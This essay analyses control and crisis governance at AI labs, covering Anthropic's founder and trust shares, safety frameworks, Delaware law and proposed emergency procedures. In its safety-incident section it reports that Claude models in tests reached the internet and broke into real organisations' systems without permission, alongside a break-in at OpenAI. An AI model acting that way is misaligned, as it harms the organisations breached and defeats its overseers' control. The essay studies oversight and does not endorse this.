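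The founders' share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that each founder may name a confidential, ranked list of successors. Reuters, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), counts those successors towards the minimum. If so, founder control could outlast the founders, and outsiders might not know in advance who would inherit a vote. Under the same majority rule, two people could direct the group if it shrank to three.

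### Can shareholders still overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for keeping the details secret and for never showing that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

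Shortly before the listing, loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust itself and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. From this, loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. A separate voting agreement, which might limit which directors the trust could choose, was also private.

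The listing terms only partly answer the criticism. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders if they vote together, and the trust's right to elect directors doesn't expire. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role is consistent with an earlier Business Standard report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that their special shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

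If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has protected the trust from outside investors but left it exposed to insiders. Founders and staff are the people most likely to object if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive. Anthropic's staff might be able to override the trust by voting, where OpenAI's had to threaten to leave in 2023. There is a reasonable case for such an override, because the trustees pick their own successors and would otherwise answer to nobody. But it would also mean the trust can't be relied on to prevail in a dispute with a united company.

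### Labs inside larger companies

A lab that belongs to a larger company is under that company's sole control. The parent owns the lab's shares, so it can replace the lab's managers and set its budget. The parent's board settles disputes that the parent's own managers can't, and the people who elect that board have final authority.

Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg. Elon Musk is the chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and has supervoting shares in SpaceX. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held just over half of the votes for years. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the matter.

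DeepMind's history shows how little bargaining power a subsidiary may have. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal structure of its own, and that Google had refused. DeepMind's researchers could have found other jobs, but the lab relied on Google for money and compute.

Whoever holds the controlling votes can make a decision final even if it is a bad one. Reuters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. Shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, but Meta had resisted.

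### What the safety frameworks leave open

Share structures determine who can replace the people in charge, but not who may stop a dangerous training run. Many labs cover that in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies.

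They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

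The gap between the median score and the score for combining the best practices was widest on governance, at 20% versus 75%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. When a policy doesn't name anyone, the chief executive will probably decide. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice if managers ignored the policy.

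The study measures written commitments, and Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written. Some rules have also changed since the study, including OpenAI's on serious alerts. But a vague promise is hard to enforce even where the law covers it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026.

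### Four shocks

The table applies these rules to four emergencies. Its last column is inferred from public documents and reporting, and a lab may well have private rules that fill some of the gaps.

| Shock | Lab | Who may decide | What they depend on | Step with no known written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO gone overnight | Anthropic | The board | Other founders, staff | Who runs the company until the board chooses |
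| | OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group | Staff, investors | Who runs the company until the board chooses |
| | Lab with a parent | The parent's chief executive | The lab's researchers | Who decides if the parent's controlling shareholder is also gone |
| Compute or credit cut off | Anthropic | Management; the board and founders for a sale | Suppliers, lenders | Which work loses compute first |
| | OpenAI | Management; the Foundation for a sale | Suppliers, investors | How a rescue would fit with 21 days' notice to California |
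| | Lab with a parent | The parent's management | The parent's other income | How much compute the lab can count on |
| Government order | Anthropic | Management, judging by June 2026 | Official permission | When the board must vote |
| | OpenAI | Management | Official permission | Who may agree to an informal request |
| | Lab with a parent | The parent's management | Permission for all its businesses | Who represents the lab's interests |
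| Serious safety incident | Anthropic | Management | Monitoring, staff reports | What happens if outside evaluators disagree |
| | OpenAI | On-call staff; a board committee for releases | Monitoring, staff reports | Who may restart a stopped run |
| | Lab with a parent | Management of the lab or parent | Monitoring, staff reports | Who can overrule the controlling shareholder |

#### The chief executive is gone

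Anthropic would probably cope well if Dario Amodei resigned or died. Six co-founders would still direct the controlling share, and his sister is already president. A dismissal against the founders' wishes would be much harder.

With a full board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. But Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. The trust's three remaining directors could then at best tie a vote. The certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have one in a vote on his own job, so a tied motion would have failed. A vacancy can therefore deprive the trust of its majority in a crisis, although the trustees could fill the seat if they acted quickly enough.

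Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei. The founders couldn't do what Mullenweg apparently did at Automattic, because their share gives them no vote on the trust's directors. They would have to overrule the trust with the employees' help, or threaten to leave. The founders include Tom Brown, who runs compute, and Chris Olah, a leading researcher, and the trustees have no comparable team ready to replace them. The reasons Reuters lists for losing a place in Founder LLC include quitting and removal for cause, but not dismissal without cause, so Amodei might keep his say over the controlling share after losing his job. He would most likely negotiate a return, much as Altman did at OpenAI in 2023.

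OpenAI's present directors have a clear right to dismiss Altman, but they would face the same problem with staff and investors as their predecessors did. Google could replace the head of DeepMind in a day if the researchers accepted the choice. Meta and SpaceX are more fragile in one respect. If Zuckerberg or Musk died, his company would lose both its chief executive and the person who settles its disputes. The directors might have to pick a successor before knowing how his heirs or trustees would vote.

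#### Compute or credit runs out

Anthropic has far more money than Stability AI ever did, but also far larger bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases of compute and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz counted about $800 billion in compute commitments of all kinds, against $131 billion in hand. These payments are due over many years, and Anthropic's operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, so a sudden cash shortage would require something like a collapse in revenue or lenders refusing to extend credit.

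A rescuer could not gain control of Anthropic just by buying Class A shares, because those shares can never carry more than 49.9% of general votes, however many the company issues. A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block a sale. This protects the company's mission from a hostile bidder, but it also means that a desperate company might have to win over both groups in a weekend. The trust has no money to replace the rescuer's, so its veto is credible only if it is willing to let the company fail. Amazon and Google have almost no votes, but as suppliers they could decide whether to give Anthropic more time to pay.

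A rescuer who wanted control of OpenAI would have to wait out the 21 days' notice that the company must give California, or lend it money in the meantime. The state's attorney general would presumably be flexible if the alternative were bankruptcy, but that is a guess.

DeepMind is the best protected of these labs from outside creditors, because Google has large profits and its own chips and data centres. But Google might need the compute for something else. The lab's leaders could then protest, but they could not switch to another supplier.

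#### A government order arrives

Management has to respond first, regardless of who holds the votes. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models allowed too little time for anyone else to respond first. Trustees whose only power is to choose directors would normally learn of the decision after managers had made it.

The trust has one possible source of warning. According to loops, Anthropic must notify it before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. An order to hand over a model might therefore trigger a notice, but the trustees could do little beyond asking their directors to resist in court.

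A government can withhold more from a larger company. SpaceX needs launch licences and sells rockets to the armed forces, so an official who wanted xAI to withdraw a model could threaten the rocket business. The government also depends on those rockets, which gives Musk some leverage. He could sacrifice one business's interests to protect the other's, and xAI's researchers would have no formal say in the decision.

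#### A serious safety incident

Anthropic has already had a small version of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into real organisations' systems without permission. Like OpenAI, it learned of the problem too late for anyone senior to decide whether to stop the tests.

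The trust is badly suited to such an event because replacing a director does not stop a running model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust chose both, so the committee is reasonably independent of the founders. But Narasimhan also runs the drug company Novartis, and neither director can be expected to follow a test in real time.

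In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. This could help by making an outsider more likely to notice a problem, but it gives the outsider no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such a power is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI is ahead of the other labs on stopping a run, because its staff have had to do it.

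At Meta or SpaceX, an alarmed safety team would ultimately have to appeal to a controlling shareholder. If he agreed, he could stop everything at once, which no one at Anthropic or OpenAI can do so easily. If he disagreed, the team could only resign or go to the press or a regulator.

### Quick decisions or an independent check

Founders with enough votes can end a dispute before it damages the company, as Mullenweg apparently did at Automattic, but there is also little to stop them if they are mistaken.

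Anthropic's seven founders are a middle case. Amodei needs the support of three of the others, so unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, he can't dismiss every objection. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years. They are more likely to correct one another's small mistakes than to question a belief they all share.

The trust's members might question such a belief, since they have separate careers and no shares to protect. They can do this better over years, by choosing directors who ask for evidence, than over a weekend. In an acute crisis, the trust would have no money and probably few friends among the staff, and its members would know only what the board and managers told them. Shareholder votes would not win the staff's loyalty either, but the founders already have it.

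The trustees may still have more influence than this suggests. Many people joined Anthropic because it promised to put safety ahead of profit, and the trust is part of that promise. If the trustees explained publicly why they opposed the founders on a safety question, some employees would probably side with them. The founders would then struggle to win the employee votes they apparently need to overrule the trust.

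## Procedures a lab could commit to in advance

A lab can write better crisis rules before a crisis starts, but it then has to follow them during one. The people who would gain from breaking a rule in a crisis often have the power to waive it. OpenAI's managers can relax the 30-minute rule they wrote, and Swiss officials had a tested plan for Credit Suisse but were free to set it aside.

### Why advance promises fail

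*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a good plan can fail even if everyone agrees on the goal. In its simplest example, a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government pays for levees it never wanted. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best beforehand but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

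A lab's board can end up in the government's position. Suppose it has put the chief executive on leave and promised not to reverse this until investigators report. The staff are deciding whether to threaten a walkout. The board values a finished investigation at 100, giving in at 40 and a walkout at 20. Once the staff have made the threat, the board does best to give in. The staff can predict this, so they make the threat.

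Now suppose that breaking the promise would lose the board 25 points, perhaps because the directors would have to resign. Giving in is then worth only 15, so the board would hold out, and staff who want to keep their jobs have no reason to threaten a walkout. The board gets 100 and avoids the penalty. This works only if the penalty exceeds the 20 points the board would save by giving in, and if staff believe it would apply. If they walk out anyway, the board gets 20 instead of the 40 it could have had by giving in without the promise.

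Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested making rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance by having Congress pass tax and monetary rules that take effect only two years later. A lab's crisis rules are useful only in emergencies, so an exception that let the lab change them quickly in an emergency would defeat their purpose. A lab needs a delay on rule changes that still applies in a crisis, and someone outside the dispute who can shorten it.

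How firmly a promise binds the lab depends on where the lab writes it down.

| Where the promise is | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board | Hours |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board too | Hours, if the board can do it |
| Charter | The board and shareholders together | Weeks, or a day if a few people hold the votes |
| Contract | The company and the other party | As soon as both agree |
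| Agreement with a regulator | The company, with the regulator's consent | When the regulator agrees |

A contract won't hold a lab to a procedure if the other party also wants to drop it. If OpenAI had promised Microsoft in 2023 to finish any investigation before reinstating a chief executive, Microsoft would probably have released it from the promise within days. The power to waive a rule should belong to someone whose interests are harmed when the lab breaks it, such as a trust with a duty to the mission or a state attorney general. OpenAI's promise to give California 21 days' notice of a change of control comes close to this, because OpenAI can't waive the promise itself.

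### What Delaware law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets the limits on what they can promise.

#### Emergency bylaws

Section 110 of the Delaware Code lets directors adopt emergency bylaws, which shareholders can repeal. The bylaws apply during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster, an epidemic or other catastrophe, a declared national emergency, or a "similar emergency condition". While they apply, they override the charter and the rest of the company statute. They can let any officer or director call a meeting and let whoever attends make binding decisions. They can also name people in advance to serve as directors if too few directors are available. Anyone who follows them is liable only for wilful misconduct.

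Legislators wrote Delaware's law on emergency board powers with nuclear attack in mind and added pandemics in 2020, according to Levenfeld Pearlstein's *Delaware Expands Emergency Board Powers in Response to Pandemic* (2020). A board's dispute with its chief executive resembles neither. A government order against one company probably doesn't qualify as an emergency, though a widespread cyberattack by a lab's own model might.

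The clause on national emergencies is too broad to be a useful trigger if read literally, because the United States has dozens of declared emergencies in force at any time, mostly to support foreign sanctions. A company can narrow the clause, as in one set of bylaws reproduced by CapEdge, which applies only when an emergency makes it hard to assemble enough directors for a valid meeting. A survey published by Best Lawyers found that about a fifth of the US-incorporated companies in the S&P 500 had some form of emergency bylaws in August 2021.

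Labs have a particular reason to adopt emergency bylaws. If a company has none and too few directors can attend a meeting in an emergency, its officers fill the empty seats in order of rank. At a lab, the chief executive's deputies could become directors when the board most needed to supervise them. The bylaws could name trustees or other outsiders instead.

A lab has to use ordinary bylaws for a leadership dispute. Those bylaws can cover almost anything about how the company runs, but they can't override the charter or the law.

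#### Removing directors and filling their seats

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* usually lets majority shareholders remove directors without cause, a power that probably brought Mullenweg back at Automattic. But if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter says otherwise. And only the shareholders who elect a particular director can remove that director without cause, so other shareholders can't use this power against directors chosen by a trust.

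The remaining directors can usually fill an empty seat, even if only one is left. Under section 223, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, directors elected by a class of shareholders can fill vacancies among themselves. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the trust's three remaining directors could therefore have filled the seat that Jay Kreps left in May 2026. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223* adds that if fewer than half of the seats are occupied, anyone with 10% of the voting stock can ask a court to order an election. A board that resigns in protest may therefore let a large investor choose its successors.

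#### Agreements with shareholders

The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed that its board would get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking various actions. In February 2024 a Delaware judge held that terms like these were invalid because they conflicted with the board's legal authority to manage the company. The state legislature quickly amended the company statute to expressly allow such agreements, adding section 122(18), effective 1 August 2024, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

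The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judge in January 2026, but only because the shareholder had sued nearly ten years after the agreement was signed. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026), the court treated the terms as voidable rather than void, so a challenger can lose by waiting too long. The court reasoned that the company could have put the same terms in its charter, as McGuireWoods explains.

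Under Delaware Code section 122(18), a lab can now promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or that it will get a named person's consent before taking them. A court won't enforce a term against the lab if the term conflicts with the lab's charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

Anthropic's trust holds a share, so Anthropic could sign a contract requiring the trust's consent before anyone changes the company's crisis rules. OpenAI Group could do the same with the OpenAI Foundation, but the two boards overlap, so the Foundation's consent would be a weak check.

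### Ten procedures, their costs and their weak points

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed versions of several of these procedures, including fixed triggers, an independently funded supervisor and tests in front of outside observers. The law firm Foley urged boards to bring in lawyers, bankers and communications experts before a decision as large as Altman's dismissal. The rest are inferences from the crises described earlier. No lab has said it has adopted them as a set, and the specific numbers are illustrations.

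#### Deciding who is in charge

Written triggers start the crisis rules without a vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading, which the exchanges set while everyone is calm. A lab could pick events that are easy to count, such as a fifth of the technical staff threatening in writing to resign, or cash falling below 60 days' spending. False alarms would somewhat reduce customers' and investors' confidence in the lab. People can also manipulate a threshold, for example by rushing to collect the last few signatures.

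A lab also needs to name an interim CEO in advance, because research on successions suggests that plans reduce uncertainty and that delay does harm. The board could keep a ranked list of three people who have agreed in writing to serve for 30 days, with a bylaw that automatically puts the first available person in charge. The bylaw is a better tool than a directors' consent that takes effect on a future event, which Delaware also allows. The consent expires after 60 days, every director has to sign it, and any of them can revoke it, so a chief executive on the board could block it. One drawback of the bylaw is that the people on the list may start to behave like candidates. The bigger weakness is that someone who agreed to serve may later refuse, and the company can't force them to.

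Putting the chief executive on paid leave during an investigation is easier to justify than dismissal, since the board needs only a serious concern. The chief executive's contract should permit leave, specify who pays for whose lawyers, and suspend access to the company's systems. An investigator from an agreed list would have 30 days to report. The chief executive could use that time to organise, and staff would not know who will lead them. Leave also fails if the chief executive can replace the board, as apparently happened at Automattic within 33 hours.

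The board should prepare an evidence file and a public statement before it acts. An outside lawyer could check three to five documented examples and confirm that each witness will stand by them. Foley points out that OpenAI's board published its short statement on a quiet Friday before a holiday week, which left the news coverage to everyone else. Preparing a file takes weeks and creates more chances for a leak. The main weakness is that witnesses may change their minds once they see which side is winning.

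#### Surviving the dispute

A lab can measure its cash reserve in days by dividing its available cash by what it would lose each day if investors stopped putting money in. For a lab losing $50 million a day, a 90-day reserve is $4.5 billion. If that money earns 4% in the bank but could earn 10% in the business, keeping it in the bank costs the lab $270 million a year. Managers will be tempted to spend the reserve on a promising training run, so the trust or another outsider should have to approve withdrawals.

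Compute is harder to save, because unused computing time is lost. A lab can own some chips, or pay a second supplier for the right to use its data centres at short notice. It should calculate how many days it could serve its customers and run its safety monitoring on that capacity, and test whether its models work there. The lab would be paying for capacity it seldom needs, and the second supplier may be short of chips at the same time.

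Supply contracts should continue through a change of leadership. For 90 days after the chief executive leaves, a clause could stop the supplier from cancelling, demanding early payment or reducing service because of the departure. This is the opposite of the loan terms that treat a chief executive's departure as a default. Suppliers will charge for the clause, and it covers only what they already owe, so they could still refuse favours such as extra time to pay.

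A lab could protect staff equity so that employees don't lose money when the board disciplines their boss. It could promise to buy some of their shares at the agreed price if a leadership dispute stops a planned sale. Foley values the sale that OpenAI's staff were expecting in 2023 at a billion dollars, and puts the company's annualised revenue at over $1.6 billion. Replacing the whole sale would have taken about seven months' revenue, so a realistic promise would cover only part of it. The promise also wouldn't influence employees who simply prefer the old chief executive.

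Getting rival companies to promise not to hire the staff would be cheaper, but US competition law treats a bare no-hire agreement as illegal, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle employees' claims over such agreements. A narrow, temporary limit on recruiting might survive in court if a real joint project needed it, but relying on this would be risky for a lab, especially in California. Labs might also break antitrust law by sharing some safety information directly, so *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government or private body handle that information.

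#### Outside help and practice

An independent trustee with a budget and lawyers could decide whether a trigger had occurred and whether to waive a rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying outside supervisors from a fund to which every participating lab contributes, so that no lab directly pays the people who check it. They also propose time limits for taking a concern from a named manager to the board and then to an outside body. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. A few million dollars a year would pay for good lawyers, but it would not make the staff loyal to the trustee, and a trustee who knows little about the lab may trust whoever they happen to reach there.

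A rehearsal takes a day or two of senior people's time. A lab can practise losing its chief executive to an accident, which is less awkward than practising a dismissal and tests most of the same steps. An observer would record how long it took to reach the directors, pay suppliers and move essential services. But a rehearsal can't show whom participants would support in a real dispute, because they know their jobs aren't at risk.

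A resolution plan for a lab would list who can use and copy the model weights, which services must keep running, and which buyers would be unacceptable. Banks' resolution plans, known as living wills, have mostly helped officials prepare and have been poor guides to what officials would do. A lab's plan would have even less force, because no authority has a duty to carry it out and a bankruptcy court could prefer the highest bidder. Terms that already bind a buyer, such as the lack of voting rights on FTX's Anthropic shares, would be more reliable.

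### Making emergency powers end

Under Section 110, emergency bylaws stop applying when the emergency ends, but the section sets no deadline for deciding that the emergency is over. People who acquire extra power in a crisis can usually find reasons to keep it. The Roman Republic limited its emergency dictators to six months and barred the consul who appointed a dictator from appointing himself. A lab could likewise give emergency powers a fixed end date and withhold them from whoever declares the emergency.

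In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. In the version he summarized in The American Prospect, a president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend the powers for two months by a simple majority. The next extension would need 60%, the one after 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman says he is not committed to the exact numbers. He also wanted the political opposition to control the committees that supervise the emergency, so that legislators voting on an extension would not depend on the government for information.

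Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, replied by warning against talk of leaving the ordinary constitution behind in times of danger. The worry also applies to a company, though less is at stake than when a country detains suspects without trial. Directors who have an emergency procedure will be tempted to call an ordinary disagreement an emergency.

Ackerman's percentages also don't suit a small board. With seven directors, a simple majority is four votes, but 60% and 70% both mean five, so one of his steps disappears. It would be simpler to count votes. Delaware lets bylaws require more than a majority, so a lab could use a schedule like this one:

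| Period | Votes needed out of seven |
|---|---|
| First 3 days | None, if the trustee confirms the trigger |
| Next 7 days | 4 |
| Next 7 days | 5 |
| Last 7 days | 6 |
| After 24 days | The powers lapse |

The director whose conduct is in dispute should not vote, but the number of votes needed should stay the same, so that nobody gains by excluding opponents. Directors who vote against an extension should get the same documents as those who vote for it. The drawback is that two directors could end the powers in the last week while the danger was still real. That risk is tolerable if the powers only preserve the existing position, for instance by keeping an interim CEO in place. The same rule would be bad for a pause on a dangerous model, which should continue until someone shows that restarting is safe.

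### November 2023 with these rules

We can estimate how much control OpenAI's board would have had if it had adopted all ten procedures a year earlier. We treat Altman, the staff, Microsoft and Thrive as one side, and score full control over who leads the company and who sits on its board as 100. Under Nash's formula, the board gets 50 plus half the difference between its fallback score and the other side's. All the fallback scores are assumptions based on the events of that weekend.

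On Thursday, the rules would have required a checked evidence file and a written commitment from the interim CEO before the vote. Whether or not Murati agreed to be named as a source, the directors would have known her position before they acted, and they could have approached someone like Emmett Shear that night instead of on Sunday.

On Friday, the board would have put Altman on leave for 30 days, published a few examples and briefed Microsoft properly. Altman would still have been an employee, so recruiting colleagues for a rival could have breached his duties to OpenAI.

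Thrive would probably still have suspended the share sale, and Microsoft would still have drawn up its plan on Saturday. The rules don't forbid either. But OpenAI would have promised to buy some of the employees' shares, which would have weakened Thrive's pressure.

The board would not have appointed a third chief executive on Sunday. The interim CEO's written terms would not have included the power to rehire Altman, so the board and management would have been less likely to work against each other in public. A staff letter would probably still have appeared on Monday, but with fewer signatures.

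| Day | Fallbacks as it happened (board / Altman's side) | Board gets | Fallbacks with the rules (board / Altman's side) | Board gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 40 / 20 | 60 | 45 / 15 | 65 |
| Saturday | 30 / 35 | 47.5 | 40 / 20 | 60 |
| Sunday | 20 / 50 | 35 | 40 / 25 | 57.5 |
| Monday | 5 / 60 | 22.5 | 35 / 30 | 52.5 |

Adding the procedures one at a time to Monday's position separates the useful ones from the rest.

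| Procedure added | Board's fallback | Altman's side's fallback | Board gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Committed interim CEO and published reasons | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Leave instead of dismissal | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Partial protection of staff equity | 35 | 30 | 52.5 |
| Reserves, supply contracts and a resolution plan | 35 | 30 | 52.5 |

The interim CEO and the published reasons account for more than half of the improvement. If Murati had promised her support and then withdrawn it, and the published reasons had persuaded nobody, the board would have had 35 even with everything else in place. If every procedure had worked only half as well as assumed, the board would have had 37.5, a better bargaining position than it actually had but still a losing one.

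Reserves and supply contracts would not have helped OpenAI, which wasn't about to run out of cash or compute that weekend. They would have been far more useful at Stability AI, which could not pay its cloud bills. A resolution plan would have helped little, since Microsoft could have blocked a merger with Anthropic. Triggers, a trustee and rehearsals aren't in the table because they would have worked mainly through the other procedures, by making the board prepare. A rehearsal might have revealed Murati's reluctance months earlier.

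The replay leaves out the chance that the preparations would have leaked. If Altman had found out, an ally might have replaced Toner and the board might never have voted. Suppose the board's position would then have been worth only 10. The slower process is still worth more than the 22.5 of Monday's actual position unless the chance of discovery is above about 70%. If the procedures work half as well, that threshold falls to about 55%. Sutskever, who feared discovery, might have put the chance higher than either figure. The directors could reasonably have chosen speed, but they could still have secured Murati's commitment first.

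### Objections

#### The rules could protect bad leaders

A chief executive on leave has time to gather support, and a board with 90 days of cash can ignore complaints that deserve an answer. The rules that would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023 would also help directors who had dismissed a good chief executive out of spite. Fixed end dates and an investigator whom neither side controls limit the damage. The rules should give the lawful decision-makers a few weeks to find out the facts, but not keep anyone in office after that.

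Rules made by a founder who controls the votes deserve more suspicion. The founder could call a restriction on dismissal a safety measure, and a shareholder agreement might legally include it. A simple test is whether the rule also limits the founder. If the board needs a trustee's consent to end an investigation, the founder should need it too.

#### People will argue about the triggers

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules shift discretion to the people who define, measure and verify the trigger, rather than removing it. Someone would still have to decide whether an angry group chat counts as a threat to resign. Triggers based on countable events leave less room for argument, but they miss anything nobody thought to count, as the official measure of capital did at SVB.

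One answer is to let the trustee start the procedure without a trigger and explain why in writing. The first steps should be easy to reverse, like a board meeting or a pause on large contracts, so that a false alarm does little harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the supervisor publish every override, so that outsiders could see whether a lab kept making exceptions to its own rules.

#### Directors can't promise to stop using their judgement

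Delaware directors must act loyally and inform themselves before deciding, and they can't give up these duties by contract. A board that followed its crisis plan knowing the plan would wreck the company could breach these duties. Any authority the board delegates to an officer remains subject to the board's authority. Section 122(18) lets a company bind itself by contract to a shareholder, but the directors must still consider whether to perform the contract or break it and face the consequences.

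A lab can allow for this by promising a process instead of a result. Directors who agree to hear from an investigator before reinstating someone are still free to decide, and will probably decide better. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, so preparation lowers their personal risk.

A nonprofit's mission makes this harder. Foley notes that Delaware courts measure nonprofit directors' duties by standards developed for ordinary companies, and doubts that OpenAI's directors could lawfully have put humanity's interests first to the exclusion of investors and employees. That is debatable, since OpenAI had told its investors that the mission came before profit. But a board that might one day let the company fail for its mission should get a legal opinion, and perhaps clearer wording in its charter, long before a crisis.

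#### A government can override all of it

No bylaw or contract lets a company ignore a lawful order. Requiring a trustee's consent would not have delayed the Swiss emergency decree on Credit Suisse or the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

A lab can still decide who responds to the government. It could authorise two people to accept or contest an order, have them tell every director and the trustee within an hour, and require a written record of any informal request they accept. It could then require a board vote within three days, in time to go to court or change course. The two people would need the power to comply before the vote, because an order like the one Anthropic received can take effect at once.
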